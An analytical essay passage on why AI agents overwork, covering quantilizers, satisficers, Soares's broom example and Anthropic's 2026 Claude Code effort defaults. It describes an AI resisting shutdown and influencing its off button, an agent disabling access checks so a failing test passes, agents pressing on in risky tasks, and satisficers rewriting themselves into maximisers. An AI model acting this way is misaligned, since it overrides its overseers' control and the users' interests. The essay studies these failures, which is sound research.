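These rewards penalize token use, and some adjust the penalty for difficulty, but they rarely reflect how a mistake would affect the user. That effect determines whether giving up on the hard question is a failure. At 100 tokens per second, the longer attempt takes 90 seconds more and raises the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points, so it saves time on average if a wrong answer would waste more than three minutes.

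At the same speed, a penalty of λ = 0.0001 treats a correct answer as worth 100 seconds of waiting. If a wrong answer would waste ten hours, the penalty should be 360 times smaller, or about 0.0000003. CODA applies the same penalty to a riddle and a drug-dose conversion if they are equally easy, and it penalizes length most when all 16 answers are correct. But a model that is wrong 5% of the time will get every answer right in 44% of groups of 16, and that error rate matters much more for the dose than for the riddle.

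A developer could adapt Inkling's training to account for stakes by writing several versions of the same question and penalizing each token less when a mistake would do more harm. For example, a question about a drug could come from a curious student in one version and from a nurse about to give the drug in another. Since the versions would be equally difficult, the model would have to learn to judge the stakes from the request. Someone would still have to decide how much harm each mistake would do.

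The user's quality threshold is harder to include in the reward. A sum is finished once it's correct, but a grader that scores reports on a scale can keep giving higher scores for improvements the user doesn't need. A reward closer to satisficing would give the full score once the report was good enough for that user, and nothing extra for further improvements. To train a model this way, developers would need to know what each user would have accepted, and they can seldom learn that from ratings or from users accepting a report without comment.

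## Whether excess effort is a failure of alignment

An AI system is aligned when it tries to do what the people it works for want. Whether excess effort counts as a failure of alignment depends largely on why the system does too much. If training left the user's time out of the system's goals, the system has the wrong goals. If its goals do include saving that time but it misjudges how much more work would help, the problem is poor judgement rather than wrong goals.

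### Limits that users leave unsaid

Someone who asks an assistant to correct the date on a poster wants the right date. They also want it soon, at a reasonable price and without changes to the rest of the poster, though few people would think of saying so. The value of the result to this user is roughly

U = quality − cost in time and money − harm from side effects.

A system that pursues quality alone will look like a good assistant as long as more work brings large improvements. Once the improvements shrink, the user wants it to stop, but it carries on. On this view, excess effort is a sign that the system is pursuing something other than what the user wants.

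The argument has some force, because developers train models on rewards that depend only on whether the answer is correct, and the usual code tests don't penalize a needless backup. OpenAI's principles for agents include costs in what the user must agree to, so an OpenAI agent that runs up unexpected costs breaks the company's rules too.

The idea is older than today's assistants. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls it mild optimisation and lists it among eight open research problems. A mild optimiser would achieve its goal reasonably well and with reasonable certainty, and then stop. In one counterexample, the operators ask for only 1,000 paperclips, and the system uses every resource it has to make sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors weren't faulty. An agent that keeps rerunning passing tests does something similar on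 a small scale.

Taylor and colleagues noted that many systems of their time were mild optimisers only because they lacked resources and ability. They expected these limits to become less dependable as AI improved.

### The broom and the cauldron

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor and colleagues also worked, illustrated the problem in a 2017 talk that MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. An earlier MIRI talk, *AI Alignment*, had used the same example. Soares imagines that Mickey programs the broom to choose actions with a high expected score, where a full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one scores 0.

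Soares finds two faults in this program. The score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as a flooded workshop (−10 on Soares's scale) or someone's death (−1,000,000). The broom also tries to maximize its expected score. Even when it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, another pail might help, because the cauldron could have a leak. The broom can always try to become a little more certain, even though the goal looks modest because the score can never exceed 1.

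For example, suppose another pail would raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.95% and add a 1% chance of flooding the workshop. The broom's expected score rises by 0.0005, so it fetches the pail. By Mickey's values, the expected change is 0.0005 − 0.01 × 10, or about −0.1, so it should stop.

Maximising doesn't cause the trouble by itself. If Mickey had subtracted 0.001 from the broom's score for each pail, it would have stopped even without any risk of a flood, just as Stigler's car buyer stops visiting dealers. Soares worries that people can't list everything they care about, and that a powerful system with an open-ended goal turns even small omissions into large problems.

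### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a mild optimiser that doesn't need a full list of downsides. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best 10%.

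Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Let D(a) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Then

Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions above the cutoff, and Q(a) = 0 for actions below it.

An action exactly at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left. At *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring action in the base distribution.

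No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Let c(a) be some harm that the score leaves out, with c(a) never below zero. Then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm from acting like the base distribution, even if nobody foresaw that harm.

In an invented example, developers might get a failing test to pass in 1,000 equally likely ways. One is to switch off the program's access checks, which does $100,000 of damage but scores highest because it is quick and always works. The other 999 do no harm.

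| Policy | Chance of switching off the checks | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate a random developer | 1 in 1,000 | $100 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1 in 100 | $1,000 |
| Maximiser | Certain | $100,000 |

Here the quantilizer does ten times as much damage as a random developer, which is the most the bound allows at q = 0.1. If the harmful action had ranked below the top 100, the quantilizer would never have picked it.

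Quantilizers do less to prevent ordinary excess. Suppose developers run a test suite between one and ten times, with each number equally common, and every extra run raises the score slightly. Developers average 5.5 runs, but a 0.1-quantilizer always does ten. It works as hard as the most thorough developers in the base distribution, whether or not the user needs that many runs, though it won't run the tests a thousand times, because no developer does.

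Choosing the base distribution is also difficult. Taylor and colleagues call it the main problem, because a random action from the top 1% must be likely to solve the task, while a random action from the whole distribution must be safe.

MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The bound suggests one reason for concern about agents, which make many decisions in a row. If an agent quantilizes three steps separately at q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely (10 × 10 × 10). Quantilizing over whole plans would keep the factor at ten, but it would require specifying how likely a person is to follow each plan.

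Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for instance, a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. In all three games, the quantilizers beat systems trained to maximise the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in a game with a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the pinball game, which was the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied.

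The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer built on a generative model, such as a language model, is more dangerous than that model to the extent that it is more powerful. It also points out that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. The simplest way to get one draft from the best tenth is to keep writing drafts until one qualifies, which takes ten on average, so using this method to prevent overwork would itself add work.

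Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects satisficers and quantilizers because their safety benefits would not justify limiting an agent's planning and performance on every task. This objection is weaker against a quality threshold that depends on the request. The model would have little performance to lose on easy tasks, and the threshold could be much stricter for a question about a drug dose.

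### Whether a satisficer would stay one

Satisficing can also lead to excess effort, because a minimum threshold doesn't rule out plans that do far more than required. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty and takes the first plan that qualifies. That plan might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, goes further and argues that a satisficer has no reason not to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so putting one in charge gives at least as much expected utility as remaining a satisficer. If the satisficer can modify itself easily, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to reach its target. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably about as dangerous as maximisers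 unless something specifically prevents this change.

Readers of the post replied that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that it has no reason to refuse either, since both options meet the target. If it hasn't yet reached the target, changing may be the better option.

One reader supported Armstrong with the example of a game show. A contestant who wants an expected nine paperclips gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the nine, so she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and expect nine. She can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximiser. Another reader suggested that she could choose her whole strategy at the start and plan to refuse the nine. She then wouldn't have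 to modify herself, but in this game she would act exactly as a maximiser does.

Another reply is to cap the value of each outcome instead of the average value. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. An agent that gets no value from paperclips beyond the ninth would reject that gamble and make nine. But Armstrong regards this agent as a maximiser with a limit on its utility. It might obsessively count the paperclips it already has, which is the same problem the broom has.

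Quantilizers partly avoid this problem. MIRI points out that maximising, though it can be a very effective way to satisfice, isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If people would almost never hand a task to a maximiser, that action has a tiny probability in the base distribution, and a quantilizer can make it at most 1/q times as likely.

Assistants don't normally rewrite their own goals in the middle of a request, so Armstrong's argument doesn't literally describe them. But an agent can start other agents or write a program that runs all night, and a threshold for the result doesn't prevent this. The agent also has to count the resources used by the work it delegates.

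### Poor calibration instead of a wrong goal

The first argument against calling excess effort misalignment is that models err in both directions. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic says that effort "can be miscalibrated in either direction".

Saxton also ran one model 18 times on two small tasks at low, medium and high effort. Every run got full marks, but high effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the coding task and a third longer on the mathematics task. Results like these show that the extra time was unnecessary, but they don't show whether the model had the wrong goal or misjudged the task.

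Even a perfectly aligned assistant will often do more than a request turns out to need. Suppose it has to decide in advance how long to work, and each unneeded minute wastes one minute of the user's time, while each missing minute causes nine minutes of repairs. Another minute is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that it is needed, so the assistant should work long enough for nine requests out of ten. Most of its users could say afterwards that less work would have been enough, but the assistant would still have made the right choice.

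This defence covers reasonable precautions against uncertainty, but not producing 13 solutions to 2 + 3 or guarding against a failure that the agent has good evidence can't happen. In those cases, the model could have known beforehand that the work was pointless. Errors in both directions don't prove that the goal is right either, since a model could care too little about the user's time on one task and lack the skill to solve another.

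Lack of skill explains some excess, as when an agent edits working code because it hasn't noticed the bug is gone. But telling the agent it could leave the code alone also reduced unnecessary edits when it had noticed, so in those cases it seems to have misjudged the request rather than the code.

### Cheaper computation

As computation gets cheaper, wasted tokens will add less to the provider's bill, but they will still take up the user's time, which often costs more. For the software repairs that Sun and colleagues priced, cutting token prices by 90% would lower the full cost of GPT-5.6-sol's average task at xhigh by only 24%, from $4.62 to about $3.50.

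Faster hardware would also shorten the wait, but not the time a person needs to read an overlong report or review changes they never asked for. Cheaper computation also lets an agent do more before anyone objects to the cost. If limited resources keep many systems mild, as Taylor and colleagues suggest, falling prices make it more important that a system stop when it has done enough.

### The harm from doing too little

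The third argument is that too little effort can be worse than too much. If a lower effort setting saves a minute on each of 20 tasks but causes one extra failure that takes half an hour to fix, the user is ten minutes worse off.

In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and the company removed the instruction four days after introducing it.

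A system that stops early to save tokens when the user needs a careful answer fails to do what the user wants. This is a good reason not to impose a blunt limit on effort, but it doesn't show that excess effort is harmless or that it can't be misalignment. In both cases, alignment depends on whether the system weighs the user's time, money and risk as the user would.

### How to tell a wrong goal from a wrong estimate

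A system that misjudges the value of more work and one that ignores the burden on the user can behave the same way on a single task, but they should respond differently when researchers change the situation.

| Change | Expected response if the estimate is wrong | Expected response if the goal ignores the user's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Give the system good evidence that another check would almost certainly find nothing | It stops | It checks anyway, because the chance isn't zero |
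| Say that the user urgently needs the result | It stops sooner | It does as much as before |
| Allow far more time than the task needs | It leaves most of the time unused | It uses the time for ever smaller gains |

Existing experiments come close to some of these tests, and their results are mixed. Agents in ParanoiaEval did far less unnecessary checking when the user said how much was enough, which is evidence against a fixed drive to do as much as possible. But they hardly responded to evidence that something else was already handling the risk. The models that largely ignored point values in the exam experiment may have given the points too little weight or been unable to plan a budget.

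The extra computation that agents use on easy tasks at higher effort settings resembles the third row. But a user who selects high effort has asked for more work, so the extra computation doesn't show that the model ignores the user's wishes. A cleaner test would raise the time limit without changing the effort setting.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) points to another explanation. It tested whether agents would quit when a task became risky or ambiguous, and found a strong "compulsion to act" in most of them. Explicitly telling the agents they could quit made them considerably safer with little loss of helpfulness. These results come from one benchmark, ToolEmu, and may not hold elsewhere.

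Together with the result on working code, this suggests that many agents have learned to read a request as a demand for action. They often stop once the user says that stopping is acceptable. Reading requests this way is still a failure to work out what the user wants, so it is misalignment in the broad sense. But it is much less worrying than the broom, which would fetch more water whatever Mickey said. There is only weak evidence that the agents are misaligned in the narrower sense of pursuing a wrong goal.

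### Needless checks and dangerous persistence

In theory, the same goal can cause both trivial excess and dangerous persistence. Soares's broom, which aims to fill a cauldron, adds more water than it needs to. It also resists when Mickey tries to stop it, because the cauldron is less likely to end up full if the broom is switched off. Rewarding the broom equally for being switched off creates a new problem, since it may then try to influence whether Mickey presses the button.

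The same is not necessarily true of current agents. Much of their excess work consists of tests, backups and other precautions, whereas an agent that switches off an access check to finish its task takes too few precautions. Training an agent to be more careful might therefore increase excess work but make the agent less likely to switch off access checks. Penalising every extra step might have the opposite effect, and remove precautions that would have prevented real damage.

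A compulsion to act could cause AI assistants both to make needless edits and to press on in risky situations. Giving them permission to stop helps with both problems, but that doesn't prove the problems have the same cause.

Researchers could run a better test by training an agent to avoid needless work on harmless tasks only, then measuring how often it exceeds its authority on tasks it has never seen. If unauthorised actions also became rarer, and the agent had neither lost skill nor simply learned to do less of everything, that would be evidence that excess effort and unauthorised action share a cause. Without such evidence, a redundant test run is a reason to adjust the agent's instructions, but not to expect that it will ignore an order to stop.

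### Who gains from more or less effort

Excess effort may reflect the provider's interests as well as a model's failure to learn what users want. The provider trains the model and sets the default effort, and its interests can differ from the user's.

A provider that charges by the token earns more when its models write more. At $10 per million tokens, 2,000 needless tokens cost a customer two cents, which few would notice. Across 50 million requests a day, they would bring the provider $1 million a day. Under a fixed-price subscription, the same tokens bring in no extra revenue and take up hardware, so the provider gains by cutting effort as long as customers don't notice and leave. When hardware is scarce, a provider that charges by the token also has less reason to sell needless tokens, because it could sell that capacity to someone else.

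Sun and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 on the moral hazard this creates, in which the seller can benefit from behaviour the buyer can't observe. Checking the token count would catch a provider that reported more tokens than its model wrote, but not one whose model wrote more than the user needed.

An independent auditor could detect unnecessary reasoning by rerunning a random sample of requests at several effort levels and having people grade the results without knowing which level produced them. This would show whether the default was too high or too low on average, though not for any one customer. The auditor would also need to count the user's time and the harm from mistakes, or the lowest effort level would look better than it is.

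These incentives don't show that any provider has deliberately padded its models' reasoning. Competition also limits how much padding a provider could get away with, because large customers compare what it costs to finish a task. But if a provider did set effort to serve its own interests, a model that followed the setting would be doing what its developer intended. The user would still get the wrong amount of work, and training the model to understand the user's wishes better wouldn't solve the problem.

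### When Anthropic lowered the default

Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in 2026 show how hard it can be for users to tell whose interest a default serves. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort in Claude Code to high. Some users then complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model was slightly less capable at medium effort but much faster on most tasks, and medium effort let subscribers do more before reaching their usage limits. On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default.

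The effort setting affects how long users wait. Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that it also affects how many steps Claude takes before checking back with the user. After Anthropic lowered the default effort level, users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They said they would rather have more intelligence by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. Anthropic called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff" and restored the higher default on April 7.

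Some of the complaints that spring were not about effort. From March 26, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful, and the instruction to write less followed in April. Neither can explain complaints from before March 26, but Anthropic says it found the early reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The episode is therefore better evidence of what users wanted than of how much the lower setting reduced quality.

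Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money or moving scarce computing power to newer models. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied the change was connected to a shortage of computing power. Its stated reasons are plausible, since long waits and usage limits do bother users. But the change would also have reduced the computation each subscriber used, so both users and the company stood to benefit, and outsiders can't tell how much each interest influenced the decision.

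Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the team tries to avoid changing settings on users' behalf, so it had shown a message that let people opt out of the change and displayed the effort level the first few times they opened the program. But Fortune (2026) reported in April that people who paid for the Pro versions of Claude's desktop app and of Cowork, another Anthropic product, couldn't change the default there.

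After the complaints began, Anthropic added startup notices and a more visible effort menu to Claude Code but, according to Anthropic, most users stayed on the medium default. Some may have been content with it, and others may not have known that the setting had changed their results. So for most people, Anthropic decided how much work Claude did by choosing the default.
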